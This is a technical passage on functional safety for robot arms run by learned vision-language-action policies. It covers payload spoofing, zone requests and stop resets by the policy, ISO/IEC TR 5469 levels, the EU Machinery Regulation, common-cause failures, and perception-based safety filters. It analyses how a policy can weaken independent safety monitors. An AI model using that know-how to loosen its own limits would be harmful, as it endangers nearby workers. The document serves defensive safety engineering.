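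The protocol also cannot check whether a message was true when it was sent. If the GPU computer wrongly reports that the area is empty, the protocol will deliver that report unchanged.

### A policy that sets the payload

ISO defines payload as the mass of everything attached to the arm, including the workpiece, so the value changes with every pick. Many arms let the task program set the payload value. A developer could reasonably have the policy's software estimate the mass of each object and send the value to the controller.

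The controller uses the payload to separate the weight of the load from contact with a person. Suppose the arm presses a load down onto someone with a true force $F$. If the real payload is $p$ and the declared payload is $\hat p$, the controller's estimate of the force is

$$\hat F = F - (p - \hat p)\,g$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. If the arm picks up a five-kilogram casting and the software declares zero, the error is 49 newtons. With the force limit at 100 newtons, the controller lets the arm carry the casting, because the apparent pull of 49 newtons is below the limit. It then lets the arm press down with up to 149 newtons before stopping. That exceeds the 140-newton clamping limit for the chest, although nobody has touched the force limit or its checksum.

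This arrangement fails the definition because the policy changes $\theta$ in a way that permits more force. The integrator can fix this by setting the force limit at 91 newtons. In this calculation, the true force then cannot exceed 140 newtons for any real and declared payloads between zero and five kilograms. This limit causes more false stops, because an undeclared casting uses up more than half of it before the arm touches anything. Alternatively, the safety controller could weigh the load while the arm is stationary and reject a declared value that doesn't match.

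### A policy that requests a faster zone

Suppose the policy finishes a delicate grasp at reduced speed and requests the normal speed limit for the trip to the tray.

If a request from the GPU computer is enough to switch the limits, the safety function is not independent of that computer. The computer then supplies $z$, so its output is a safety input and needs the same reliability as the speed limit. Sending the request over a safety protocol or a two-wire input does not remove this dependence, because the decision to send it may be wrong.

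The design passes if a safety-rated laser scanner sets the highest speed and the policy can only choose a lower one:

$$v_{\text{limit}} = \min(v_{\text{requested}},\ v_{\text{scanner}})$$

A wrong request can then make the robot slow but not dangerously fast. The scanner has to cover every approach to the robot, because the controller allows full speed whenever the scanner reports an empty area. Some developers want the policy's cameras to overrule the scanner when it stops the arm unnecessarily, but that would remove this protection.

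### A policy that restarts the robot

After a protective stop, some arms accept a network command that clears the stop and lets motion resume. Developers like this because a policy under test may trigger dozens of stops in a day.

Whether the safety controller may clear a stop automatically depends on what caused the stop. Suppose someone steps into a scanner's field and steps out again. If the field covers the whole area within the arm's reach, nobody is in danger once it is empty, so the safety controller can clear the stop itself and the policy may then continue sending setpoints. This design meets the definition because $r$ comes from the scanner.

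If someone can walk through the field and stand beyond it, an empty field doesn't show that the area is clear, so a person has to check before resetting the robot. A person also has to check after a stop caused by excessive force, because the arm may be pinning someone's hand and the policy may not recognise the hand in its camera image. If the policy clears the stop and repeats the motion, the arm squeezes the hand again and triggers another stop. The person remains trapped even though the force limit works every time. This design fails because the policy controls $r$ when nothing has shown that the danger is over.

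### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. It offers guidance rather than requirements and sorts AI by its relation to safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it without changes as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-related system. At A1 the AI can make decisions automatically, while at A2 it cannot, for example because it only runs diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI that developers use only to design the system. Level C covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

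The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III. A VLA probably belongs in Class III because there is no specification to test it against.

At level D, engineers can apply existing safety standards whatever the AI's class, and the AI may continue learning in use. At every other level, including C, the report identifies no adequate set of methods for a Class III policy.

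A policy that alone selects the faster zone or clears a force stop makes a decision inside a safety function, which is level A1. A policy that sets the payload is at level C at best, and arguably A1, because its value goes directly into the force calculation. With the repairs described above, a designer could aim for level D in all three cases.

The report's example of level C makes that harder. It describes an AI technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". Every learned policy does this, since a clumsy one runs into the limits more often than a skilled one. It makes more sense to read the example as requiring the integrator to show that the safety function keeps its rating at the highest demand rate the policy could cause. The stop counter described earlier would provide that evidence. A literal reading would put even a fully segregated VLA at level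 C, where no accepted method exists. That seems too strict, because the report's scope expressly includes using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a different use of the same guidance. The German research institute trained a motion planner for Hitachi by trial and error and surrounded it with protective and monitoring software. In simulation, an arm had to move a workpiece while a worker entered its space in various ways. Across 10,000 test scenarios, each added measure raised the share of runs that ended safely, and all the measures together raised it further. The measures sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely alone, which the institute considered an acceptable loss of productivity. These results support the monitoring software, but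 they are success rates for one planner and one task, whereas the independence argument is meant to hold for any planner.

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing by the German standards body DIN, the Part 1 project began in February 2025, and its scope again includes conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which will contain worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. An integrator who claims level D today therefore has no finished specification to certify against.

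### The EU Machinery Regulation

The same boundary will soon have a legal consequence in Europe. The Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. It singles out safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", as well as machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers must have an outside body assess these products, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

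On a plain reading, this requirement does not cover a learned policy behind an independent safety controller, because the policy does not ensure a safety function. The requirement probably does cover a policy that selects the speed limit by itself.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers networks that stop learning before delivery. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because their behaviour evolved during training. On that view, most machine-learning components that carry out safety functions would need outside assessment. Intertek sells such assessments and its opinion has no official status, but a manufacturer would be unwise to plan on the opposite reading.

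Other provisions apply even when the policy has no safety role. Connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. This covers a GPU computer plugged into a robot controller. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings if doing so could create a hazard. This rules out the unsafe version of the payload case. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if restarting is not hazardous. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, so a checksum alone is not enough.

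The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". A safety controller can enforce the movement space with workspace limits, but it cannot use speed, force or position limits to determine whether an arm reaching for a knife is still doing its defined task.

The EU has also moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of its AI Act, through a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Negotiators disputed the change for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. The Machinery Regulation still applies from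 January 2027, so it may be in force for up to 18 months without its detailed AI requirements.

A factory that retrains its policy every week also has to consider the rule on "substantial modification". A physical or digital change counts if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. New weights for the same bracket task would normally not qualify if the safety controller is independent of the policy. New weights that let the robot open boxes with a knife could qualify if the factory has to add a scanner and reprogram the safety controller to keep people away.

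## Common-cause failures

A safety controller can reject everything the GPU computer sends and still fail at the same time as that computer. If both are in one cabinet, they may share a power supply and heat the same air, and one technician may configure both. The two channels inside the safety controller usually have even more in common.

In a common-cause failure, one event disables two or more channels that should fail separately. For example, a cabinet fan stops and both processors of the safety controller overheat. In a cascading failure, the fault starts in one channel and spreads, as when a capacitor shorts and the surge destroys the other channel. In a coincidence, the channels fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a relay contact welds shut unnoticed, and a transistor in the other channel breaks down months later.

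*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, explains how ISO 13849 treats multiple faults. Designers count a fault and any further faults it causes as a single fault, and they do the same with several faults that share a cause. They may ignore unrelated faults that happen at the same instant, because this is extremely unlikely. If a fault goes undetected, however, another may occur in the months that follow.

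More frequent testing makes it less likely that both channels will have failed independently at the same time, and electrical isolation stops a failure in one channel from spreading to the other. To guard against a common cause, the designer has to remove whatever the channels share, protect both channels from the cause, or make them different enough that it affects only one.

### The beta factor

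The beta factor, $\beta$, is the share of one channel's dangerous failures whose cause also disables the other channel. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, gives this formula for two channels that can each stop the machine alone:

$$PFH = \big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2\, T + \beta\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is each channel's rate of undetected dangerous failures and $T$ is the time between tests that would reveal them. The squared term is the rate at which both channels fail independently in the same test interval. One of the two channels fails first at a rate of $2\lambda$. That failure goes undetected for half a test interval on average, and the chance that the other channel fails in that time is $\lambda T/2$. Multiplying the two gives $\lambda^2 T$.

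Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Hauke and colleagues cite yearly testing as the minimum for relay outputs at PL d with Category 3.

| $\beta$ | Shared causes (per hour) | Independent double failure (per hour) | Total (per hour) | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | $0.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 114 times |
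| 2% | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $0.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 35 times |
| 10% | $10 \times 10^{-8}$ | $0.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 9 times |

Even with a common-cause fraction of 2 per cent, shared causes contribute more than twice as much to the total as independent failures that happen to coincide. At 10 per cent, shared causes account for almost the whole total, which moves from the PL e range to just inside PL d. Monthly tests would lower the total by about a quarter if the fraction is 2 per cent, but by only 6 per cent if it is 10 per cent, because they reduce only the contribution from coinciding independent failures.

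Hauke and colleagues write that a beta factor of 10 per cent almost completely removes the benefit of redundancy. A second channel does add almost nothing compared with a single channel whose self-tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous failures in time, because both designs would reach about $10^{-7}$ per hour. The claim seems too strong if the alternative is one untested channel, since two channels are still nine times better. The comparison with a tested channel supports the decision in ISO 10218-1:2025 to accept a well-tested single channel, at least where designers cannot keep two channels separate.

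### The 65-point checklist

Nobody can calculate $\beta$ precisely for a new design. IEC 61508 provides a long scoring list that leads to values between 0.5 and 10 per cent. ISO 13849 uses a shorter list of eight measures, described here from its 2015 edition:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against electromagnetic interference, or contamination in hydraulic and pneumatic systems | 25 |
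| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 |
| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overheating and other overloads | 15 |
| Protection against other environmental conditions, such as vibration and humidity | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible common-cause failures during design | 5 |
| Training of designers | 5 |

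The designer scores each measure against common-cause failure in full or not at all. Categories 2, 3 and 4 require at least 65 of the 100 points. The requirement covers Category 2, even though it has only one working channel, because one event could disable both that channel and its test equipment.

The standard treats 65 points as equivalent to a beta factor of 2 per cent. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report with more detailed formulas, confirms that the simplified method in the 2023 edition still uses this value. The report's own formulas allow other values. The choice of beta factor can greatly affect the calculated PFH. In Lundteigen's teaching example, two contactors with a beta factor of 10 per cent have a combined PFH of $5.2 \times 10^{-8}$, of which shared causes contribute $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$.

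A design with neither diversity nor separate signal paths can still score 65 points, enough to pass, if it earns all the other points. Two identical processors running the same program on one circuit board could therefore pass. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a compromise, which engineers can justify "empirically, but not scientifically". The method is a reasonable minimum for design work, but passing does not show that only 2 per cent of a particular controller's failures have a shared cause.

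### What the policy computer and the safety controller can share

The common-cause checklist compares the channels of a safety function, so an integrator could complete it without considering the GPU computer. A cause that affects both the safety function and that computer is dangerous if it weakens the safety function while the policy is still moving the arm, whether or not it also makes the policy's motion worse.

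| Shared cause | When it merely stops the robot | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Voltage disappears, the drives lose power and the brakes close | A surge damages both safety channels, or the voltage sags just enough to cause wrong calculations |
| Heat | A temperature monitor cuts drive power | Both safety channels exceed their rated temperature and give wrong results |
| Electromagnetic disturbance | The controller detects corrupted messages or disagreement between two wires | Both channels receive the same false signal |
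| Clock | It stops, and a timer with its own clock cuts power | It runs fast, so the measured speed is too low |
| Network switch | Safety messages arrive late or not at all | An integrator has sent a stop signal through it without a safety protocol |
| Software library | It crashes | It gives both computers the same wrong position |
| Configuration tool | It writes an impossible value, which the controller rejects | It writes a plausible but wrong limit |
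| Calibration file | It is missing or corrupted | It gives both computers the same wrong location for the arm |
| Maintenance error | A technician leaves a safety cable unplugged | A technician leaves a bridge across a safety input after a repair |
| Cyberattack | Malware shuts down both computers | An intruder loosens the limits and then commands the arm |

Designers make robot motion depend on continuous power and valid messages, so a missing signal usually stops the robot, but a false signal that looks normal does not. A slight voltage sag can cause such a false signal, which makes it more dangerous than a complete power cut, even though the power cut disables more equipment.

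A shared clock can cause this kind of failure. The safety controller calculates joint speed by dividing the change in an encoder reading by the elapsed time. If its clock runs 25 per cent fast, it overestimates that time, and a tool moving at 312 millimetres per second appears to be moving at 250. Two channels that use the same clock will calculate the same wrong speed. A second, independent clock would reveal the error.

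Heat can also make the calculated PFH inaccurate. Hauke and colleagues note that failure-rate databases usually assume reference conditions, such as an ambient temperature of 40 °C. ISO 13849 does not explicitly require designers to adjust the rates for other conditions. If an integrator later installs a GPU that releases several hundred watts of heat in the same cabinet, the PFH on the certificate may no longer apply. Separate cooling and a safety-rated temperature cutout would address this.

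A shared calibration file can hide a dangerous position error. Suppose the file places the arm's base 10 centimetres from its true position, and both the policy and the safety controller's workspace limits use it. The arm reaches 10 centimetres too far towards a person, but the safety controller does not stop it because the limits have shifted by the same amount. If technicians measured the base separately for the policy and the safety controller, an error in one measurement could cause an unexpected stop.

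A beta factor has little meaning for a cyberattack. It describes how often natural events or manufacturing defects affect both channels, but an intruder can deliberately disable both and wait until someone is within the robot's reach.

### Why lockstep processors run a few cycles apart

Many safety controllers contain lockstep processors, two cores that run the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. This works well against soft errors, in which a particle or a brief disturbance flips a bit without lasting damage. A particle normally strikes only one core, so the outputs differ. ISO therefore leaves soft errors out of the failure rates it uses to calculate common-cause failures. A separate draft revision of ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) adds an annex on soft errors.

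A disturbance on a shared clock or power line reaches both cores of a lockstep processor. If the cores are executing the same instruction at the same instant, their electrical states may be identical, and a brief voltage dip can flip the same bit in both. The comparison circuit then receives the same wrong result from each core and detects no error.

*SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes a processor that staggers two cores running the same program so that a fault affecting both does not cause identical errors. The leading core receives each input immediately, and the other receives it a few clock cycles later, typically two or three. A circuit delays the leading core's outputs by the same number of cycles, then compares them with the other core's. A voltage dip might hit one core while it multiplies two numbers and the other while it is still loading them, so the resulting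 errors differ and the circuit detects them.

With only two cores, the circuit cannot determine which result is correct. That is acceptable for most robot arms because the controller can stop the arm whenever the results differ.

Staggering the cores does not help with a programming error, because both still run the same program. Doran and Lang (2021), in *Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance*, describe a looser arrangement in which each processor has its own clock and memory and the system compares finished results. This lets the processors run different programs on different hardware, so a mistake in one program may make the results differ. The arrangement requires more memory, and detection may be slower.

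Slower detection is often acceptable. Sarraseca and colleagues give the example of a car's braking software that has 200 milliseconds to make a decision and runs every 50 milliseconds. If the processor detects an error at the end of one run, it still has time to repeat the calculation.

### Two copies of one chip

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redundant prototype built from two inexpensive general-purpose chips. Both are Rockchip RK3588s, which have ordinary processor cores and a small neural accelerator. Each chip analyses camera images independently and can stop the robot when someone enters a danger zone. The chips have separate memory, storage and power domains. They exchange a regular "heartbeat" signal, and each measures the other's supply voltage.

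The researchers injected four kinds of fault. The system detected a hung neural accelerator in 2 milliseconds, a voltage sag in 38 and a lost heartbeat in 52. It took about two seconds to report a sensor fault, because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. After a voltage sag or a lost heartbeat, the affected chip took about 40 seconds to restart while the other chip kept protecting the area.

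These results support the claim that the prototype can survive the loss of one chip. The 40-second restart matters little if failures are independent. At $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, the chance that the second chip fails during the restart is about one in 90 million. This calculation does not apply if the event that stopped the first chip also affects the second.

Huang and colleagues report no test of a fault common to both chips. Two identical chips can share a design flaw or a faulty driver. If they also run the same neural network, both may fail to detect a partly hidden worker, even while their heartbeats and voltages remain normal. A flaw that crashes both chips would probably stop the robot, but one that makes both report an empty area would leave it running.

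The researchers write that the architecture meets Category 3 requirements but do not claim full certification. Identical chips would lose the checklist's 20 points for diversity but could still earn up to 80, so the design could pass. Better evidence would come from tests that lower the supply voltage to both chips at once, heat their shared enclosure, and give both the same difficult images. Replacing one chip with a laser scanner and a conventional safety controller would remove many of the shared causes.

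### The policy as a source of demands

In the reliability calculation, the learned policy is a source of demands on the safety function. For example, a policy that exceeds the speed limit once every ten minutes produces a demand rate of six per hour. The policy is not a redundant channel, because it does not perform the safety function if the safety controller fails.

ISO defines PFH as the average frequency of unmet demands and assumes at least one demand a year. Above that minimum, the demand rate barely affects the calculated PFH of a two-channel system, apart from the contactor wear described earlier, because once both channels have failed permanently, the next demand goes unmet whenever it comes.

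The demand rate matters more for a single-channel Category 2 design, where the self-test has to find a failure before the next demand. ISO 13849 therefore specifies at least 100 tests per demand on average. At that rate, with regular tests and randomly timed demands, about one failure in 200 is followed by a demand before the next test. At one test per demand, this happens after more than a third of failures. Hauke and colleagues report that 25 tests per demand raise the PFH by only about 10 per cent, an increase designers can include in their calculation.

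For the policy that creates a demand every ten minutes, 100 tests per demand means one test every six seconds. An hourly self-test would be adequate for a carefully programmed arm that reaches its limit once a week, but not for this policy. The standard also accepts a test at each demand, provided the robot reaches a safe state before anyone is in danger.

Frequent demands can reveal some failures, but not always usefully. Lundteigen notes that a demand reveals the failure of a single device because the machine does not stop. In a two-channel system, the working channel still stops the robot, which hides the other channel's failure unless the controller checks each channel separately.

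These calculations also omit the possibility that demands and weaknesses occur together. A temporary weakness causes harm only if a demand arrives while it lasts, so the timing matters. Let condition $c$ be present for a fraction $q_c$ of the time, with demand rate $r_c$ and probability $u_c$ that the safety function cannot act. The frequency of unmet demands is then

$$f = \sum_c q_c\, r_c\, u_c$$

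Suppose a cabinet overheats 1 per cent of the time. When it does, the GPU slows down, late action chunks make the arm jerk, and the policy places one demand an hour on the safety function instead of one every hundred hours. The probability that the safety function fails to act is $10^{-4}$ when the cabinet is hot and $10^{-6}$ otherwise. Calculating the rate of unmet demands separately for hot and normal periods, then averaging by time, gives about $10^{-6}$ per hour. Multiplying the average demand rate by the average probability of failure gives $4 \times 10^{-8}$, about 25 times too low. The numbers are invented, but the underestimate arises whenever both quantities rise together.

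Common-cause failures can also occur when all the hardware is working. In the earlier example of a longer gripper with an outdated tool centre point, the speed limit applies to the wrong point. If the policy has never trained with this gripper, it also misjudges distances and moves badly. The speed limit is least reliable in the first hour after the change, when demands on it are most frequent, and no beta factor covers this. A poorly lit area can have a similar effect if the policy and the safety system rely on the same cameras.

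Hauke and colleagues warn that PFH is a theoretical measure of design quality and cannot predict how often accidents will happen. An integrator can still reduce how often demands on the safety function coincide with conditions that weaken it. The safety controller can stop the arm before the cabinet exceeds its rated temperature, and it can hold every joint to a low speed after a tool change until someone has checked the new settings. The integrator can also record the temperature, tool and software version at each protective stop, then check the safety function under any condition where stops cluster.

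## Sensors shared by the policy and the safety system

A policy has to locate people to steer around them, and the safety system has to locate them to stop the arm when the policy does not. One sensor for both jobs is cheaper than two. An integrator can choose between three arrangements:

- **Separate sensors:** the policy and the safety system each have their own.
- **Read-only sharing:** a safety-rated sensor serves the safety controller, and the policy receives a copy of its data.
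- **Dependent safety logic:** the safety system relies on the policy's own sensor, or on the policy's interpretation of the data.

| Sensor | Separate sensors | Read-only sharing | Dependent safety logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoders | Extra parts in every joint, but a slipped encoder shows up as a disagreement | Saves a set of encoders; a wrong zero position misleads both sides | Saves little; a software fault on the GPU computer can make a fast arm appear slow |
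| Force sensor | A second sensor to buy; the policy's software can recalibrate its own freely | Saves a sensor; an overload that bends it spoils both the grasp and the force limit | Saves the rated sensor; the policy's software can reset the zero at a dangerous moment |
| Laser scanner | A second scanner to buy, and the two can interfere with each other | Saves the policy's scanner; neither side has data from above or below the scan plane | Saves the rated scanner; ordinary software may discard a leg as noise |
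| Camera | A second camera to buy, mount and calibrate | Saves a camera; the policy has to accept the rated camera's resolution | Saves the most; one dark or frozen image misleads both sides |

Read-only sharing is already normal for joint encoders, and it can preserve independence because the policy affects the measurements only by moving the arm. Laser scanners allow it too. SICK's manual *microScan3 Pro I/O, microScan3 Pro I/O − EFI‑pro* (2023) describes a scanner that sweeps infrared pulses across a plane, through an angle of up to 275 degrees, and switches off its safety outputs when something enters the protective field. This protective function is rated PL d and reaches up to 9 metres, depending on the model. The scanner also has a warning field of up to 64 metres, which is not safety-rated, and sends data to other computers over Ethernet.

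The same Ethernet connection can carry both data and configuration. If the GPU computer reads distances through it and also holds the configuration password, its software could redraw the protective field. A firewall that passes only the data output limits the GPU computer to read-only access.

A shared force sensor makes it easy to accidentally make the safety logic depend on the policy. Task programs often zero a wrist sensor before a grasp to remove the tool's weight from the reading. Suppose the policy's software zeroes the sensor while the arm is already pressing on someone with 60 newtons. If the safety controller uses the zeroed reading and has a limit of 100 newtons, the true force can reach 160 newtons before the arm stops.

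### The case for sharing

The simplest argument for sharing sensors is cost. RealSense, a maker of depth cameras, promotes its D585 as one compact sensor for manipulation, navigation and human interaction, and plans to ship on-camera person detection as beta software at launch. The Robot Report expects the D585 Pro to ship in early 2027 and lists collaborative arms among its uses. According to the trade report *Automate 2026*, a RealSense beta package for existing cameras includes human detection meant partly for "human-safety applications". Beta software may help a policy avoid people, but an integrator cannot count it as a rated safety function.

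Cameras also cover more space. A horizontal scanner detects legs in one plane, so someone can lean over the protective field and reach the machine. To allow for this, SICK tells integrators to place the edge of the field 850 to 1,200 millimetres further out, depending on the height of the scan plane. A depth camera covers a volume, so it could detect the outstretched arm itself. Intel has described a concept for a three-dimensional safety zone that uses depth cameras.

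Some safety-rated cameras already support read-only sharing. Robotics & Automation News (2023) describes SICK's safeVisionary2, which times reflected light to measure distance. The camera offers a PL c safety function within 2 metres and supplies the same kind of 3D data for navigation. PL c is below the PL d that a protective stop needs by default, although Electromag's *SaveVisionary2 safety camera* says two cameras together can reach PL d. The camera's images are only 512 by 424 pixels, which may be too coarse for a policy that handles small parts.

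Sharing sensors also gives the policy and the safety system the same position measurements. With separate sensors, the policy may place a person 5 centimetres outside a zone while the safety scanner places them inside it. The arm then stops for a reason that doesn't appear in the policy's data. DGUV notes that laser scanners measure very imprecisely at the fringes and that integrators must add the manufacturer's safety margin. A policy that receives the scanner's data and zone boundaries can plan around them and trigger fewer stops. However, an error in the shared measurement no longer shows up as a disagreement between the two systems.

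Read-only sharing is enough for most of these benefits. Dependent safety logic also saves the integrator the price of the rated sensor, but the safety system's decisions are then no longer independent.

### How separate sensors miss the same person

The same conditions in a room can degrade two sensors even if they have separate housings, cables and power supplies. For example, if a policy uses a camera and the safety controller uses a laser scanner, both beside a grinding station, dust in the air blurs the camera image and scatters the scanner's pulses. Some of the dust also settles on both windows.

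*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, radar and lidar by cause. Lidar measures distance with laser light, as a safety scanner does. The paper lists airborne dust and dirty windows as problems for all three sensors. Fog affects cameras and lidar, and low sun can also blind both. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that safety violations increased significantly when strong light disrupted the camera and lidar together. Road results can't be used to predict how often this happens in a factory, but the physical causes are the same, and SICK warns integrators not to let sunlight or halogen lamps dazzle its scanner.

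Darkness affects fewer sensor combinations, because it can keep an ordinary camera from detecting a person but not a scanner that emits its own infrared light. It therefore causes joint failures mainly when the policy and the safety system both use ordinary cameras. Occlusion depends on where the sensors are mounted. If both are on the same wall, a stack of pallets can hide a person from both, even if the sensors work differently.

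Reflections can distort distance measurements as well as hide people. SICK requires an extra 350 millimetres of margin when a retroreflector, such as the tape on a safety vest, may be within 6 metres of the protective field. The same tape can overexpose the image from a camera with its own lamp.

Calibration errors are harder to notice because the data still look sharp. If a forklift nudges a post carrying both sensors and turns it by 3 degrees, both will misplace a person 4 metres away by about 21 centimetres. In the same driving tests, a shifted lidar was among the faults that most often led to safety-critical failures, while a shifted camera rarely led to them. The two faults look alike on a checklist, so an integrator has to test which measurement the system relies on.

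### A rare condition that causes most joint misses

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared condition can matter. Suppose that in clear conditions the policy misses an approaching person once in 100 approaches and the safety sensor once in 10,000. For 0.1 per cent of operation, dust or glare degrades both, and each misses half of all approaches. Assume that the two miss independently within each condition.

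| Condition | Share of approaches | Policy misses | Safety sensor misses | Joint misses per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.9% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Degraded | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 250 |

$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.999 \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-4} + 0.001 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-4}$$

The total is about 251 per million. An engineer who tested only in clear conditions would have predicted one per million. As with the overheating cabinet, multiplying the two average rates gives a figure that is far too low, in this case 6.3 per million.

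No component has broken in this example, so neither the PFH nor the beta factor would include these misses. If the policy and the safety system used the same camera and missed exactly the same people in degraded conditions, the joint rate would rise to about 500 per million.

A joint miss occurs when the policy does not steer away and the safety system does not stop the arm, so its rate helps predict accidents. A safety case, however, should give the policy no credit. The safety sensor alone misses about 600 approaches per million, 500 of them in the degraded 0.1 per cent.

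Cutting the safety sensor's miss rate in clear conditions by a factor of ten would lower joint misses only from 251 to 250 per million. If the safety system instead recognised degraded conditions 99 per cent of the time and stopped the arm, joint misses would fall to 3.5 per million.

### Filters that use the policy's perception

Several research groups have built safety filters for VLAs. These filters change any action that would bring the arm too close to an obstacle. A filter has to know which objects are obstacles, and the policy or a related model is a convenient source of this information.

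In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the target object using π0.5, a VLA whose weights they leave unchanged. Its network contains many attention heads, small units that weight parts of the image while the network computes an action. The researchers used four trial runs to choose one head that concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. A separate network tracks the objects on the table. The filter treats the object with the most attention as the target and keeps the gripper away from all the others. If no object clearly receives the most attention, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

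They tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles added, and ran each task 50 times. A comparison filter received the obstacle's position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The following figures average the collision rates over the four groups of tasks:

| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
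| Stationary | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The gain with moving obstacles is large, and reading the attention takes less than a millisecond. But the filter removes protection from whatever the policy is heading for. If the tracker also followed hands, and the policy mistook a gloved hand for the cloth it had to pick up, the policy's attention would fall on the glove. The filter would then remove the hand from the list of obstacles, and the arm would reach for it.

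Park and colleagues also measured how strongly the head concentrated on the correct object early in each of 80 runs of the longer tasks. This measure separated later successes from failures with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that a better policy would therefore give a better filter. But the filter's information is also likely to be poorest in the runs where the policy is about to fail, which is a safety concern. Treating everything as an obstacle covers some of those cases, but not those where the policy concentrates firmly on the wrong object.

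*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a separate vision-language model to name one hazard, such as a bottle, from the instruction and a camera image before each run. A detector finds the named object, and the filter encloses it in an ellipsoid using depth data. During the run, the filter shifts the ellipsoid by tracking how points in the image move. The filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm, whereas Park and colleagues guard only the gripper.

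In simulation, Agarwal tested six patterns of hazard motion with 624 runs each, and counted a collision when the hazard was more than a millimetre out of place. With the filter, the collision rate fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, or from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent counting only runs with recorded contact between robot and hazard. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

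In the physical tests, one external camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter, and both ran on one laptop. If that camera froze, the policy would act on an old image and the filter would keep using the hazard's last observed position. The filter also relied on a vision-language model to name the hazard, which is another single point of failure. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter treated the wrong object as the hazard. These errors did not show up in the average collision rate, which was 22.44 per cent both with the model's names and with corrected ones. When the filter found no action that satisfied its constraints, it let the policy's original action through.

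Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, rely less on naming objects. On a real arm, their filter builds a map of occupied space from two lidars and two stereo cameras, so it can register an obstacle without identifying it. In SafeLIBERO, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. Because the arm has to touch its target, a neural detector draws boxes around the objects to pick up and the places to put them, and the software clears those boxes from the map. This could also erase a hand that is inside a box. The researchers state that their guarantee depends on the perception system, and that the filter cannot protect against obstacles the sensors never observe.

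All three filters made the robots safer in the tests, but a filter can improve safety without independent information. Wilkinson and colleagues trained the policy for their real arm without obstacles, and the arm ran into objects in plain view. A filter using the same image could prevent many such collisions by acting on information that the policy ignored. A benchmark with working cameras mostly measures this benefit.

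The safety filter's independence from the policy matters when the policy's perception is wrong. To test it, an engineer would darken, shift or freeze the policy's camera and measure how often the filter fails when the policy does. A safety function must meet a stricter standard and stop the arm in time under every such fault.

### Diverse sensors, self-tests and missing data

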